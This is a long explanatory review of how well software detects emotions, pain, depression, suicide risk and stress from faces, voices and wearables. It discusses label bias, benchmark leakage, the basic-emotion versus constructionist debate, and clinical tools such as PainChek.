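These figures give the share of negatively labelled faces that were smiling, not the chance that a smiling person will get a negative label. If one group smiled more in the photographs, its share could be higher even if the programs mislabelled smiling people equally often in every group. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare how often the programs mislabelled smiling people in each group. Rhue's comparison of players with similar smiles avoids much of this problem and shows a difference in the same direction.

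One possible cause is a lack of training examples. In Khan and Stinson's samples from AffectNet and RAF-DB, only 4% of images showed people with the darkest skin tones. Another possible cause is bias among annotators. Khan and Stinson cite research in which people were more likely to see anger in Black children than in white children, but their own samples had too few images of dark-skinned people to test whether AffectNet and RAF-DB contain the same bias.

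Biased labels are harder to detect than missing examples, because the benchmark treats the labels as the correct answers. If annotators mistakenly label a Black man's neutral face as angry, a program that makes the same mistake will be scored as correct. Collecting more photographs of Black people would not help if annotators labelled the new ones in the same way.

### Does the output match what people report?

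Few of these tests compare a program's output with what the people on camera reported. Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025) came close in *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, filming 40 people as they each had six conversations with a robot that explained recipes. The robot made scripted mistakes, such as interrupting or saying something irrelevant. After each exchange, participants pressed a button to say whether they thought the robot had made a mistake.

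The researchers trained programs to predict these answers from the participants' faces. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a program gives a higher score to a randomly chosen exchange with a reported mistake than to a randomly chosen one without a reported mistake. An AUC of .5 is no better than guessing, and the best program's AUC was .48.

To check whether the method was at fault, the researchers tried it on 139 short internet clips in which people looked either clearly confused or neutral. The AUC rose to .78. The test used only about 28 of those clips, and the program was no more accurate than one that labelled every clip "confused", but the AUC suggests it could pick up some obvious signs of confusion.

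People did no better with the robot conversations. Seventeen raters watched 20 of the exchanges without sound and classified 56% correctly on average, whereas answering "no mistake" every time would have scored 70%. They also agreed with one another no more than they would have by chance. Janssens and colleagues concluded that participants often noticed a mistake without showing it. If a reaction doesn't show on the face, a better camera or a larger neural network will not detect it.

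The study did not quite test felt emotion, because a participant could press the button without feeling confused or annoyed. Participants may also have shown less on their faces because they had a button to press and the robot did not respond to their reactions. Still, the study shows how a program that recognises exaggerated confusion can fail with people in an ordinary conversation.

Software can sometimes use people's faces to predict what they report feeling, as it did in *Beyond Valence and Arousal*. The two studies' results are compatible because a link between face and feeling can hold in one setting and be too weak to use in another.

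*MAD* (Guo, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer dataset that lets researchers compare different kinds of label directly. Eighteen people in their early twenties watched 16 film clips while three cameras recorded their faces. Each recording has labels for the emotion the clip was meant to provoke, what the participant reported feeling, and how observers classified the participant's face.

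Guo and colleagues tested facial recognition on these recordings using the observers' labels, sorted into positive, neutral and negative. A high score would therefore be further evidence that software can agree with observers. Researchers could learn more from the same dataset by training a program on the observers' labels and then checking its output against the participants' reports.

### Would more information help?

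Developers know about many of these problems and have proposed several improvements. The simplest is a personal baseline, comparing a face with the same person's face at rest. Some people have naturally low brows, and a program that compares them with an average face may keep detecting a scowl. Barrett and colleagues report that for one method of detecting action units in laboratory images, using the person's own neutral face raised accuracy from above 80% to above 90%, though this gain is only in detecting movements.

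Another proposal would replace the single label with a distribution of the annotators' answers. Cardia Neto and colleagues compare using a single label to making people call a cyan object either green or blue. For the photograph of the delighted woman, a distribution could include 50% surprise, 30% fear and 20% happiness instead of discarding half of the answers. The program could then learn that the picture is ambiguous.

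Cardia Neto and colleagues do not have ten annotators for each picture, so they calculate the distribution. They start with AffectNet's existing ratings of valence and arousal, and estimate a third number for how much in control the person seems. They then compare these numbers with the typical range for each emotion word. The share for fear, for example, is

share of fear = likelihood of fear ÷ sum of the likelihoods of all the emotions

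where the likelihood of fear measures how well the picture's three numbers fit the usual range for fear.

The calculation adds no new observations of the person, and any errors in the original ratings carry over. Cardia Neto and colleagues, who describe their experiments as preliminary, checked the results against people's slider ratings of how strongly they saw each emotion in a face. This is a sensible check on whether the distributions reflect what observers see, but it doesn't show what the woman felt.

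A more ambitious approach is to add other signals. Jamróz and colleagues suggest combining the face with the voice, and Guo and colleagues recorded brain activity, heartbeat, eye movements and muscle activity alongside video. In principle, these signals could show something that a still face does not.

Whether a test shows that software can detect felt emotion depends on the labels used as correct answers. When Guo and colleagues combined several bodily signals, they used the emotion each clip was meant to evoke as the label. They chose this over self-reports because people differ in how they rate their own feelings. But with these labels, a program that correctly detects boredom during a scene meant to be frightening is marked wrong. A high score therefore shows that the program can identify what kind of clip someone was watching, but not necessarily how they felt.

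Their simpler four-category scheme makes this worse because it relabels the clips meant to provoke anger as "fearful" and the one meant to provoke disgust as "sad". A program could match these labels perfectly and still be unable to tell anger from fear.

Context has the strongest support from psychology, since people interpret the same face differently in different situations. Dupré and colleagues recommend giving software information about the surroundings, but their own videos showed faces against plain backgrounds. The tests by Jamróz and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues also focused on faces, so they cannot show how much context would help.

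When researchers run that test, they will need to separate how much the program's output depends on the face and how much on the scene. A program that outputs "sad" whenever it detects a coffin will often match the judgments of observers, who may be relying on the coffin too. It could still be wrong about a mourner who feels relieved. To find out whether the face added anything, researchers could cover it and check whether the program predicted the mourners' own reports less accurately.

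Khan and Stinson suggest that developers change their claims instead of their software, by adopting Fridlund's view and presenting their programs as tools for detecting expressions that people make to communicate. A video-call program could pass on a smile as a friendly signal without determining whether the person was happy. This approach suits communication software better than security or monitoring software, whose operators often want to know about feelings that people have not chosen to show.

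## Has machine learning settled the dispute?

Some psychologists use software to study faces because a program can measure far more faces than human FACS coders can. Both camps have published machine-learning studies, and each camp's results have mostly agreed with its own theory.

### Supervised and unsupervised learning

In supervised learning, researchers give a program examples with the answers attached, and it learns to predict the answers for new examples. According to Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026), emotion software in 2005 rated the Mona Lisa 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry. These scores add up to 100%, so the program apparently divided her expression among a list of emotions its makers had supplied. It could not have rated her as bored if boredom was not on that list.

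A research program has the same limit. If it is trained on faces labeled "anger", it will apply that label to new faces, whether or not anger is a natural category with its own expression. Its success does show that the labels are related to something visible, because otherwise it would do no better than chance. But a program could also learn to sort photographs of dogs into those above and below 20 kilograms, and that wouldn't make heavier and lighter dogs two natural kinds.

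In unsupervised learning, researchers supply no answers, and the program groups examples that resemble each other. This leaves less room for the researchers' theory to influence the result, but they still decide what to measure, what counts as similar and often how many groups to accept. For example, grouping dogs by weight produces different groups from grouping them by coat. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* (Azari, Westlin and colleagues, 2020), which Barrett co-authored, questioned whether machine learning can discover the true categories of emotion, and compared the two approaches on data from the brain, the body and people's reported experience.

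### Sixteen expressions in six million videos

The largest study of faces comes from the other side of the dispute. In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021) tested whether people in different parts of the world make similar faces in similar situations. Cowen and co-author Prasad explain the method in a blog post, *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (2021).

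Annotators watched video clips with one face highlighted and marked which of 28 expressions they saw, such as amusement or awe. The researchers wanted an average person's impressions, so they gave the annotators no training or definitions. They then trained a neural network to predict these labels from the moving face and kept the 16 expressions it predicted best.

They ran this network on 3 million videos uploaded from mobile phones. A second program identified what each video was about from its images, title and description. The expressions that people associate with amusement were more common in videos of practical jokes, those for awe in videos of fireworks, and those for triumph in videos of sport. The second program might have used the faces to identify what the video was about, so the researchers repeated the analysis on another 3 million videos, this time identifying the topic from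 titles and descriptions alone, and still found the associations.

For each of 12 world regions, the researchers in effect made a table of how strongly each expression was associated with each context. They compared the tables and found that about 70% of the pattern was the same across regions. Neighbouring regions tended to match better than distant ones. Yasmin Anwar, writing for the University of California, quotes Keltner as saying that the result supports Darwin's theory that emotional expression is universal.

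The 70% figure measures how closely regions match, not how many people look awed at fireworks. If the awed face appeared in 3% of firework videos and 1% of other videos in both South America and South Asia, the two regions would match perfectly, even though 97% of the firework videos contained no awed face. The study's result is therefore compatible with the low rates at which people make the expected faces in laboratory experiments.

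The researchers also could not ask the people in the videos what they felt. Cowen and Keltner later acknowledged that networks like this one had learned from ratings in a single culture, using categories chosen in advance, and had captured less than half of the variation in facial expression even within that culture.

Still, preset labels cannot easily explain the main finding. A network trained on "awe" will find awe somewhere, but the label alone would not make it find more awe at fireworks than at weddings in one region after another. The annotators probably saw some of the background, so the network may have learned a few traces of the setting, such as coloured light on a face. Such traces seem unlikely to account for all 16 expressions.

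### What people in six countries see in a face

In *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the influence of the setting and the single culture. Cowen and Keltner were coauthors, and some of the team worked at the company Hume AI.

The researchers recruited 5,833 people in China, Ethiopia, India, South Africa, the United States and Venezuela. Each saw some of 4,659 photographs of faces, copied the expressions in front of a webcam, and rated what the person in each photograph was feeling. They chose from 48 emotions and mental states, in one of four languages. This produced 423,193 pictures of people imitating expressions, which another 7,957 people then rated.

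The imitations separated the expression from the original person and setting. Suppose one photograph shows an old woman wincing in a hospital bed. Her imitators will be men and women of various ages sitting at computers. A network that sees only the imitators has to predict the average ratings for that expression from the wince, because it cannot see her age or the bed.

The network also learned each country's ratings separately. It had no information that the Spanish word *enojo* means "anger", so it could have linked the same face to anger in the United States and joy in Venezuela.

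Brooks and colleagues found 28 patterns of facial movement that had a reliable meaning in at least one country, and 21 of them had much the same meaning in all six. For 12 of these, including the patterns for anger, disgust, fear and sadness, the words for their meanings were direct translations. Another four had close meanings, such as "contemplation" in some countries and "doubt" in others. The remaining five were consistent everywhere but not statistically significant in Ethiopia, which had the smallest sample. Some other patterns varied more, such as one that meant awkwardness in three countries, determination in Ethiopia and craving in Venezuela. Overall, 63% of the pattern of meanings was the same across countries, and the differences could reflect culture, translation or sampling error.

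This is better evidence of shared perception than most older photograph studies provide, because the agreement between countries was not built into the training. But participants still had to choose at least one word from a list, and all had webcams. The study can't show what people with little outside contact, like some of the Hadza, would see in the same faces.

Brooks and colleagues also measured perceived emotion, though their paper's title and some of its wording suggest otherwise. They describe their results as what expressions mean to "the people making them", but those people were copying expressions from photographs and rating a stranger's feelings. They do state that they were not trying to find out which movements are definitive evidence of an emotional experience.

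### Actors who do not make the standard faces

*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021), a study from Barrett's side of the dispute, used 604 photographs from two books by the photographer Howard Schatz, who had given 155 actors detailed scenes to play. In one scene, a biker comes out of a bar just as a Porsche backs into his gleaming Harley.

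The researchers asked 839 people to read the scenes without seeing the photographs and rate how strongly each evoked 13 emotions. They assigned each scene to its highest-rated emotion, while FACS coders recorded the actors' facial movements. The researchers then calculated how closely each face matched the configuration that basic emotion theorists expect:

match score = 2 × number of shared action units ÷ total number of action units in both faces

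If the expected face for anger has five action units and an actor's face has three, two of which match, the score is (2 × 2) ÷ (5 + 3), or .50.

The typical score was below .40 for nine of the 13 emotions. It was .50 for happiness, .44 for both fear and surprise, and .63 for awe, although only two scenes counted as awe. The scores were no higher when the researchers looked only at the 444 most intense scenes, although basic emotion theorists would expect stronger emotions to produce clearer expressions.

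Le Mau and colleagues write that the actors scowled in about 30% of angry scenes, and that about half of all scowls came from scenes about something else. They call the second figure a 50% false positive rate and conclude that specificity was only moderate. But that figure gives the positive predictive value, not the specificity, which was probably much higher. At 30%, the actors scowled in about 38 of the 128 angry scenes. If another 38 or so scowls came from the other 476 scenes, the actors scowled in only 8% of those, and specificity was about 92%.

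Seen this way, a scowl was quite informative. It raised the chance that a scene was angry from about 21%, the share of angry scenes overall, to about 50%. That is still much too low for someone who needs to be sure, as Le Mau and colleagues say, but the link is stronger than "moderate specificity" suggests.

The researchers also used unsupervised learning to look for groupings that the standard emotions might miss. They grouped scenes with similar emotion ratings, trying every possible number of groups, and chose the version in which the faces within each group were most alike. This gave 80 groups, of which 34 had at least moderately similar faces. Only one of the 34 had faces that resembled the expected expression for a single emotion, fear. Another had faces that combined the expected expressions for fear and surprise. In one group, the actors made Duchenne smiles, but the scenes evoked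 pride, interest and surprise as well as happiness.

Le Mau and colleagues point out that many of these groups had more consistent faces than the 13 emotions did. That comparison favors the groups, because the researchers had chosen them for having consistent faces. Ten of the 12 most consistent groups contained only two to four photographs, so few that the faces can easily match by chance. The groups would be more convincing if they reappeared in new photographs. They also depended on emotion labels, since the program grouped the scenes by their ratings on the same 13 emotion words.

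A larger problem for both analyses is that the faces were posed. Actors may avoid the obvious expression because audiences find it overacted. Le Mau and colleagues suggest the opposite bias, in which posing for a still photograph may encourage stereotyped faces. The photographs also left out information that current basic emotion theorists consider important. The coders could not record movements of the head and eyes, which make up the entire expected pattern for pride and shame, so the researchers had to estimate those by simulation.

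### The charge that models repeat their makers' assumptions

In 2026 Barrett and colleagues reviewed machine-learning studies from both camps in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. According to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Від усмішки Мони Лізи до судових вироків* (2026), they concluded that the models had only reproduced the assumptions and examples researchers had built into them, and so had not settled the dispute. The review proposes testing the same varied data under different theories, and taking voice, words and context into account.

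Barrett's group had already tried something similar with brain scans. An earlier study had matched patterns of brain activity to 34 emotion categories, using ratings averaged over a group of people. Westlin, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience*, re-analysed that study's data with few assumptions about how it was organised. They did not find the original match, but found large differences between individuals.

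Averages can hide such differences. If a clip of a spider frightens one person and amuses another, the group's average rating gives both their brain scans the same label. But an analysis that assumes less usually needs more data to detect a pattern, so its failure to find one is weaker evidence than it may seem. The result shows that the original finding depended on the method, but it doesn't show which method was right.

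Brain researchers outside this exchange have also found that machine learning does not produce a single answer. At a 2026 conference session on mapping emotions in the brain, four researchers used sophisticated machine-learning tools and reached different conclusions (Varma, 2026, *Down the Rashomon Hole*).

Barrett is one of the founders of constructionism, so the 2026 review is one side's assessment of both sides' work. A finding that neither side has won would also favor hers, because the other side has published the larger studies and made stronger claims about them.

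The charge is fair for some of the results but too strong as a general description. Cowen and colleagues chose their 28 labels in advance, and Le Mau and colleagues chose the groups with the most consistent faces. But the labels did not determine how well 12 regions would match, and Brooks and colleagues let each country's words vary freely. Le Mau and colleagues did not build in the low match scores either, because they used their opponents' categories and expected faces, and the actors could have made those faces.

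### The case for many dimensions

Cowen and Keltner argue more broadly that both older theories make too few distinctions. In *Semantic Space Theory* (2021), they treat emotion as a space with many dimensions and want researchers to measure how many distinct patterns it contains, which concepts describe them best, and whether the patterns have sharp boundaries or blend into each other.

On this view, sorting faces into six emotion categories will make them look disorderly even if they follow a shared pattern. If people smile differently in triumph, relief and affection, a researcher who labels all of these "happiness" will find a lot of variation and may attribute it to context. Reducing emotion to pleasantness and arousal loses information too. Brooks and colleagues argue that small studies are biased towards such simple models, because a few dozen faces may be enough to distinguish pleasant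 from unpleasant expressions but not doubt from concentration.

They found that observers agreed that faces halfway along a dimension showed a blend, rather than splitting into two groups. This fits Cowen and Keltner's theory but is hard to reconcile with any theory in which emotions are sharply separate.

Their case mainly lacks evidence about what people feel. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) comes closer to providing it. It used 45,231 videos of people's reactions, from North America, Europe and Japan, and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguished emotional experiences. That is fewer than the 28 that observers could distinguish in photographs, which would make sense if observers see distinctions in faces that don't match differences in feeling. But the studies used different methods, so the numbers are only loosely comparable.

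Le Mau and colleagues, on Barrett's side of the dispute, also suspect that consistent facial expressions reflect something richer than a single English emotion word can describe. Both sides expect the variation within "anger" to have a structure. Cowen and Keltner expect much of that structure to be the same for everyone, while Barrett expects it to depend on the person and the situation.

### What would count as evidence for each side?

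Le Mau and colleagues said their study would have strongly supported basic emotion theory if actors had made the expected face in more than 70% of scenes for an emotion and rarely in other scenes. Cowen and Keltner's theory needs a different test because it doesn't predict one standard face for each emotion. It has 28 dimensions and allows any number of blends, so it could describe almost any face after the fact. To test it, researchers need to check its predictions about people who have not yet been studied.

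A fair test could use recordings of people from many cultures in ordinary situations, with repeated reports of what they felt. Researchers would develop their models on some of the people and test them on the rest.

| Test | Result that would favour Cowen and Keltner | Result that would favour Barrett |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predict reported feelings in a culture the model was not trained on | Predictions are nearly as good as in the original cultures | Predictions fall to little better than guessing |
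| Add the face to a model that already has the situation | A movement points to the same feeling in most situations | The same movement points to different feelings in different situations |
| Compare one model for everyone with a separate model for each person | The shared model does about as well | The personal models do much better |
| Group the faces without using emotion words | The groups recur in new data and match reported emotions | The groups recur but match situations or goals |

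The two sides might not agree on what the results meant. Barrett and Theriault (2025), in *What's Real?*, argue that evidence has not ended the dispute partly because the two sides belong to incompatible research traditions, one designing experiments to control variation and the other to bring it out. If they are right, each side could analyse the same data and confidently reach a different conclusion.

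Agreeing on the thresholds before anyone sees the data would help. Without them, if the face improved predictions a little in every culture, Keltner could call that a universal signal and Barrett could call it too weak to read. The two camps have already disagreed in this way over whether a correlation of .30 was "reliable".

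## Can pain, depression or suicide risk be detected from a face or a voice?

Clinical states are easier to check than emotions such as anger, but each needs its own standard. Researchers can check a pain detector against the patient's own rating or a stimulus that reliably hurts. For depression, they can use a clinician's diagnosis or, more cheaply, a questionnaire. Suicide risk concerns the future, so detectors should be tested against what people do after the recording. Many published studies use a weaker standard.

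### The facial movements of pain

People in pain make a fairly consistent set of facial movements. Prkachin and Hammal (2021), in *Computer Mediated Automatic Detection of Pain-Related Behavior*, cite a systematic review of 37 studies. It found that people in pain lower their brows (AU4), tighten the muscles around their eyes (AU6 or 7), wrinkle their nose or raise their upper lip (AU9 or 10), and open their mouth (AU25, 26 or 27). In clinical pain, they also tend to close their eyes (AU43). The pattern is the same in people with and without cognitive impairment, and newborns and some other animals make similar movements.

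Much of the research on automation uses a score that Prkachin developed with a colleague:

pain score = AU4 + the larger of AU6 and AU7 + the larger of AU9 and AU10 + AU43

Coders rate each facial movement from 0 to 5, except for eye closure, which is 0 or 1. Suppose a patient's brows score 3, cheeks 2, eyelids 4, nose 0 and upper lip 2, and the eyes are closed. The pain score counts only the higher of the cheek and eyelid scores and the higher of the nose and lip scores, so it is 3 + 4 + 2 + 1, or 10 out of a possible 16.

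The clinical case for reading pain from faces is strongest for patients who cannot describe their pain, such as infants, people on ventilators and people with advanced dementia. *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients* (Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff, 2025) cites research in which pain affected up to 57% of people with dementia who had an unplanned hospital admission. Untreated pain can make these patients agitated or aggressive, or lead them to refuse care, and staff who do not know them may not realise that pain is the cause.

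### What pain software has to match

The most widely used collection of pain videos shows 25 people with shoulder problems moving their arms. By 2019, about 41% of the published research on automatic pain detection had used it. Prkachin and Hammal cite evidence that programs for detecting action units keep improving until they are trained on about 60 people.

Most of these studies compare the software's output with a trained coder's score for the same face. One early program detected 82% of the video frames that coders had scored as showing pain, and wrongly flagged 30% of the others. This tests whether software can replace the coder. It cannot show whether the program would detect pain in a patient who keeps a still face, because the coder would score that face as painless too.

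In another collection, BioVid, the correct answer for each recording is the level of heat applied. Researchers recorded 87 people at four painful heat intensities and without pain. According to *Potential applications of artificial intelligence in pain management*, a 2022 program could tell the most painful heat from no pain 73.2% of the time, which was among the best results at that point. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

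*Facial Expression-based Pain Detection* (Tarkhan, Bijani and colleagues, 2026) compared a program's pain scores with patients' own ratings. Fifty people recovering from surgery rated their pain from 0 to 10 at five points over half an hour. Their ratings correlated with the program's scores at .74, far above the .30 typical of studies linking emotions to expected facial expressions. The correlation may be partly due to both sets of scores falling as patients recovered.

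The program did worst on severe pain, classifying only 44% of it as severe. The researchers had also excluded three patients who needed opioids during the half-hour, so the study provides little evidence about the worst pain.

The program could also underrate pain in patients who smile. It multiplied its pain score by 0.7 if the patient looked happy and by 1.3 if the patient looked angry. But in *Smiling in Pain*, participants smiled in 21% of trials with painful heat, and smiled more than they did with harmless warmth.

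Mild pain often doesn't show on the face. In *Discordant Relationship Between Evaluation of Facial Expression and Subjective Pain Rating*, observers saw no pain in most people who reported a low level of it. Prkachin and Hammal describe the face as a late signal of pain. A pained expression therefore deserves attention, but its absence is poor evidence that someone is comfortable.

### PainChek and the scales it was compared with

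PainChek is a phone and tablet app for assessing pain in people who cannot reliably report it. Nursing-home staff in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom used it for more than 2.1 million assessments of 89,230 residents between 2018 and 2023, according to *Pain in people with dementia is a significant contributor*.

The app films the face for three seconds and checks for nine movements. A carer then answers yes or no to 33 questions about the person's voice, movement, behaviour, activity and body. Each sign adds one point. A total of 0 to 6 means no pain, 7 to 11 mild pain, 12 to 15 moderate pain, and 16 or more severe pain.

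The face can contribute at most nine points, so a resident who showed every facial sign and no others would be classed as having mild pain. Studies of the total score therefore test a carer's checklist with an automated section for the face, and provide much weaker evidence about what the camera could do alone.

Since most of these patients cannot rate their own pain, researchers compare PainChek with other scales that rely on observers. In a 2023 Canadian review, Brett and Severn found that all the studies in adults had used the Abbey Pain Scale, in which an observer rates signs such as facial expression and body language. UK guidelines mention this scale but do not recommend it. The company had funded or helped conduct the studies, each had fewer than 40 participants, and at least 90% of participants were white. For instance, Babicova, Cross and colleagues collected 302 pairs of assessments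 from only 22 people for *Evaluation of the Psychometric Properties of PainChek® in UK Aged Care Residents* (2021).

Newer studies are larger. Mak, Burack and colleagues (2025), in *The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool*, tested 103 residents of American nursing homes. One rater used PainChek and another used the Abbey scale, without seeing each other's results. The raters agreed 93% of the time for no pain, 69% for mild pain, 75% for moderate pain and 83% for severe pain. But PainChek's predictive value for severe pain was only 38%, which Mak and colleagues attribute to the small number of severe cases. Two of the five authors worked for PainChek.

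Sampson and colleagues studied 63 hospital patients with dementia and added the PAINAD scale as a second comparison. PainChek's scores correlated with PAINAD's at .53 when patients were resting and .79 after they had moved, but the scales disagreed much more about how many patients were in pain.

| Scale | Assessments showing pain at rest (%) | Assessments showing pain after movement (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
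| PainChek | 14 | 33 |
| PAINAD | 40 | 51 |
| Abbey Pain Scale | 43 | Not measured |

Two scales can rank patients similarly but have very different thresholds for pain. Without the patients' own reports, nobody can tell whether PainChek missed pain or the other scales overcounted it.

It is also uncertain how consistently different people using PainChek rate the same patient. When patients were at rest, two raters chose the same pain category 78% of the time, but most patients were in the "no pain" category, so the raters would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only .15. Another statistic, which is less distorted by rare categories, was .76. Sampson and colleagues regard the agreement as substantial, but the study had too few patients in the higher pain categories to show how consistently raters would identify such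 patients.

In October 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025) authorised PainChek for non-verbal nursing-home residents with moderate to severe dementia. Health workers may use it only alongside other clinical information. The risks listed by the FDA include unnecessary treatment if a score is too high and untreated pain if it is too low. The FDA also requires developers of such software to test it on the intended patients against a relevant clinical standard.

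This permission is narrow, and it does not show that residents end up in less pain. None of the studies Brett and Severn reviewed tested whether the app improved pain management.

### Depression interviews and their labels

People with depression may speak more slowly, pause more, vary their pitch less, and use more negative words, according to *Speech-based identification of suicide risk in patients with MDD* (MDD is major depressive disorder). Programs can measure these features directly, or use a neural network that has already learned general patterns of speech. Other programs analyse the transcript or the face, and analysing text has tended to work best.

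Most of the evidence comes from a few collections of interviews, above all DAIC-WOZ, in which 189 people each talked for 5 to 20 minutes with Ellie, an animated interviewer controlled by a person in another room. Participants also filled in the PHQ-8, a questionnaire with eight questions, each scored from 0 to 3. The 56 people who scored 10 or more in total were counted as depressed. An extended version, E-DAIC, has 275 participants and includes interviews with a fully automatic Ellie.

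*Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026) points out that these labels are self-reported screening scores, not diagnoses. Someone who scores 9 counts as healthy and someone who scores 10 as depressed, though they may differ by only one step on one answer. A program that matched the labels perfectly would do no better than the questionnaire, which is far simpler to use. The program would be most useful for people who would not fill in the questionnaire or answer it honestly, but the labels are least trustworthy for those people.

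Other collections use clinical judgement. For ANDROIDS, an Italian collection, clinicians diagnosed 64 of the 116 participants with depression. PDCH, a Chinese collection, contains real consultations and scores on a standard clinical scale for depression.

### How programs score well without detecting depression

Some programs classify more than 90% of DAIC-WOZ recordings correctly. One reason is leakage, where information about the test cases gets into the training data. Researchers often cut each interview into short segments. If they put some of a woman's segments in the training data and others in the test, the program can learn to match her voice to the label "depressed" and repeat it when it recognises her.

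Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, measured how much accuracy depends on whether the same people appear in the training and test data. They tested programs on segments from 38 people, using two training sets of 5,117 segments each. Only one set included other segments from those 38 people. For one program, accuracy was 97.7% with this overlap and 58.7% without it. About 70% of the people in DAIC-WOZ are not depressed, so answering "not depressed" every time would probably have beaten 58.7%.

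With the overlap, the same program's internal representation of the speech could be used to identify the speaker from among the 38 people with 91% accuracy, compared with less than 3% by guessing. The best program still reached 70% in detecting depression in unfamiliar speakers, so some programs may have learned a little about depression. But the higher depression-detection scores obtained with the overlap greatly overstate how well the programs would work on a hospital's new patients.

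Ishikawa and Duke (2026), in *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, cite a review that found this kind of leakage in at least 6 of 66 studies. Another 16 reported too little detail to check.

The interviewer's words can also reveal which participants are depressed. Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, trained some programs only on what participants said and others only on what interviewers said. On ANDROIDS, one type of program scored .79 with the participants' words and .98 with the interviewers' (F1 scores averaged over the depressed and non-depressed groups). In the American interviews, programs relied heavily on questions such as whether the person still went to therapy. An interviewer is more likely to ask that after hearing that the person has had therapy, so the program is partly using what the interviewer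 has already learned.

The effect was less consistent on the official DAIC-WOZ test. One type of program did slightly better with Ellie's words, scoring .62 instead of .59, but another did much worse, scoring .53 instead of .68. Interviewer questions don't explain every good result, but researchers who include them need to show that the program isn't depending on those questions.

### What remains after stricter tests

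Ishikawa and Duke tested a program on the E-DAIC dataset by classifying each participant after training it on all the others. Using transcripts and a language model's estimate of depression, the program reached an average F1 score of .72. They believe this is the highest score reported under such strict conditions, although it is well below those that often appear in headlines.

Ishikawa and Duke also questioned the rankings that researchers use to show that one method beats another. E-DAIC's official test has only 56 participants, so a few unusual interviews can decide which program comes first. They compared 96 versions of their programs, and the one that did best in repeated tests on the other participants came 20th on the official test. The version that came first on the official test had ranked 41st in the repeated tests.

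Programs for ANDROIDS and for CMDC, a Chinese collection, score about .95 on their own data, with no person in both the training and test sets. The programs did substantially worse when Ishikawa and Duke applied them to other collections without retraining.

In another experiment, the researchers compared passages in which a participant talked about depressive symptoms with passages in which the same person talked about other things. The text program's depression scores rose sharply when the person talked about symptoms, while the audio program's scores barely changed. Text programs may therefore depend on people describing their symptoms. A program that relies on this can be useful for sorting through long interviews, but it will not detect depression in someone who avoids the subject.

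### Patients, healthy volunteers and everyone else

Many studies compare diagnosed patients with healthy volunteers, which is easier than finding depressed people in a general population. In *Audio Frequency-Time Dual Domain Evaluation on Depression Diagnosis* (2025), for example, researchers developed a speech program using MODMA, a Chinese dataset of patients and healthy people, and then tested it on DAIC-WOZ. It beat competing methods on DAIC-WOZ, but its F1 score was much lower than on MODMA.

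DAIC-WOZ is closer to screening than MODMA is because it divides a mixed group of people by their questionnaire scores, although the group is not a random sample of the public. The comparison is imperfect because the two collections also differ in language and tasks. MODMA includes several speaking tasks, while DAIC-WOZ has only the interview.

Screening is still likely to be harder. A general population includes new parents who have barely slept, people in mourning, people with a bad cold and people taking sedatives. Many of them may speak slowly and flatly without being depressed. If a study compares severely depressed patients only with healthy, rested volunteers, its specificity will be higher than the same test would achieve in a doctor's waiting room. Its sensitivity may also be too high, because mild depression is harder to hear than severe depression.

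### Does a voice predict suicidal behaviour?

Detecting suicide risk requires an even harder comparison, because many people at risk are depressed, and depression itself slows and flattens the voice. A program that distinguishes suicidal patients from healthy volunteers may only be detecting their depression. To be useful in a psychiatric clinic, it has to distinguish high from lower risk among depressed people.

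*Speech-based identification of suicide risk in patients with MDD* describes earlier attempts. One program that used only the sound of the voice achieved an AUC of about .62 (.5 is chance) among patients with depression or bipolar disorder. Another reached .77, but it used transcripts of people's answers to questions about suicide, and the study included healthy volunteers. Much of its success may come from people saying that they had suicidal thoughts.

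Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Machine Learning-Based Case–Control Study on Suicide Risk Identification*, recorded 90 patients with depression or bipolar disorder answering positive, neutral and negative questions. Their best program in the first phase combined the sound of the voice with word counts from the answers to negative questions, and was 77.8% accurate at sorting patients into risk groups. This is a better comparison because everyone had a mood disorder, but it cannot show who would later attempt suicide.

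Following patients over time does not necessarily solve this problem. *Acoustic Analysis of Speech for Screening for Suicide Risk* used 348 recordings of 104 patients with mood disorders, made over 12 months. One program compared patients with each other, and another used changes in a patient's voice to detect when that patient had become more suicidal. The second approach is promising because it allows for people who always speak slowly. But detecting that someone's rating has worsened since the last visit is different from predicting a suicide attempt from an earlier recording.

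These results mostly concern current ratings or risk groups, and none shows that a program predicted later suicidal behaviour from a voice. A rating can be clinically valuable, since someone with severe suicidal thoughts needs help whether or not they later attempt suicide. But ratings usually depend on what the patient is willing to disclose. Developers often present voice analysis as a way round that limitation, but a program trained on these ratings may also learn to miss people who concealed their thoughts. The studies used speech rather than video, so they don't support detecting suicide risk from a face.

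### Stress from wearables

Wearable devices can monitor people for much longer than an interview can. *Researchers built an AI therapist that reads your smartwatch and earbuds* (Popa, 2026, The Next Web) describes UbiMyTherapist, an assistant from the University of Ottawa that combines changes in heartbeat timing with tone of voice and written text, and offers support before the user asks for it. The researchers' study had 24 participants, too few to establish how often such a system would miss serious distress or interrupt people who were fine.

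"Stress" can mean a demanding situation, a bodily reaction or a feeling of being overwhelmed, and each needs a different test. A program trained to detect when volunteers are doing hard sums may learn to recognise mental effort, even if some of them enjoyed the sums. A watch can detect a racing heart without identifying its cause.

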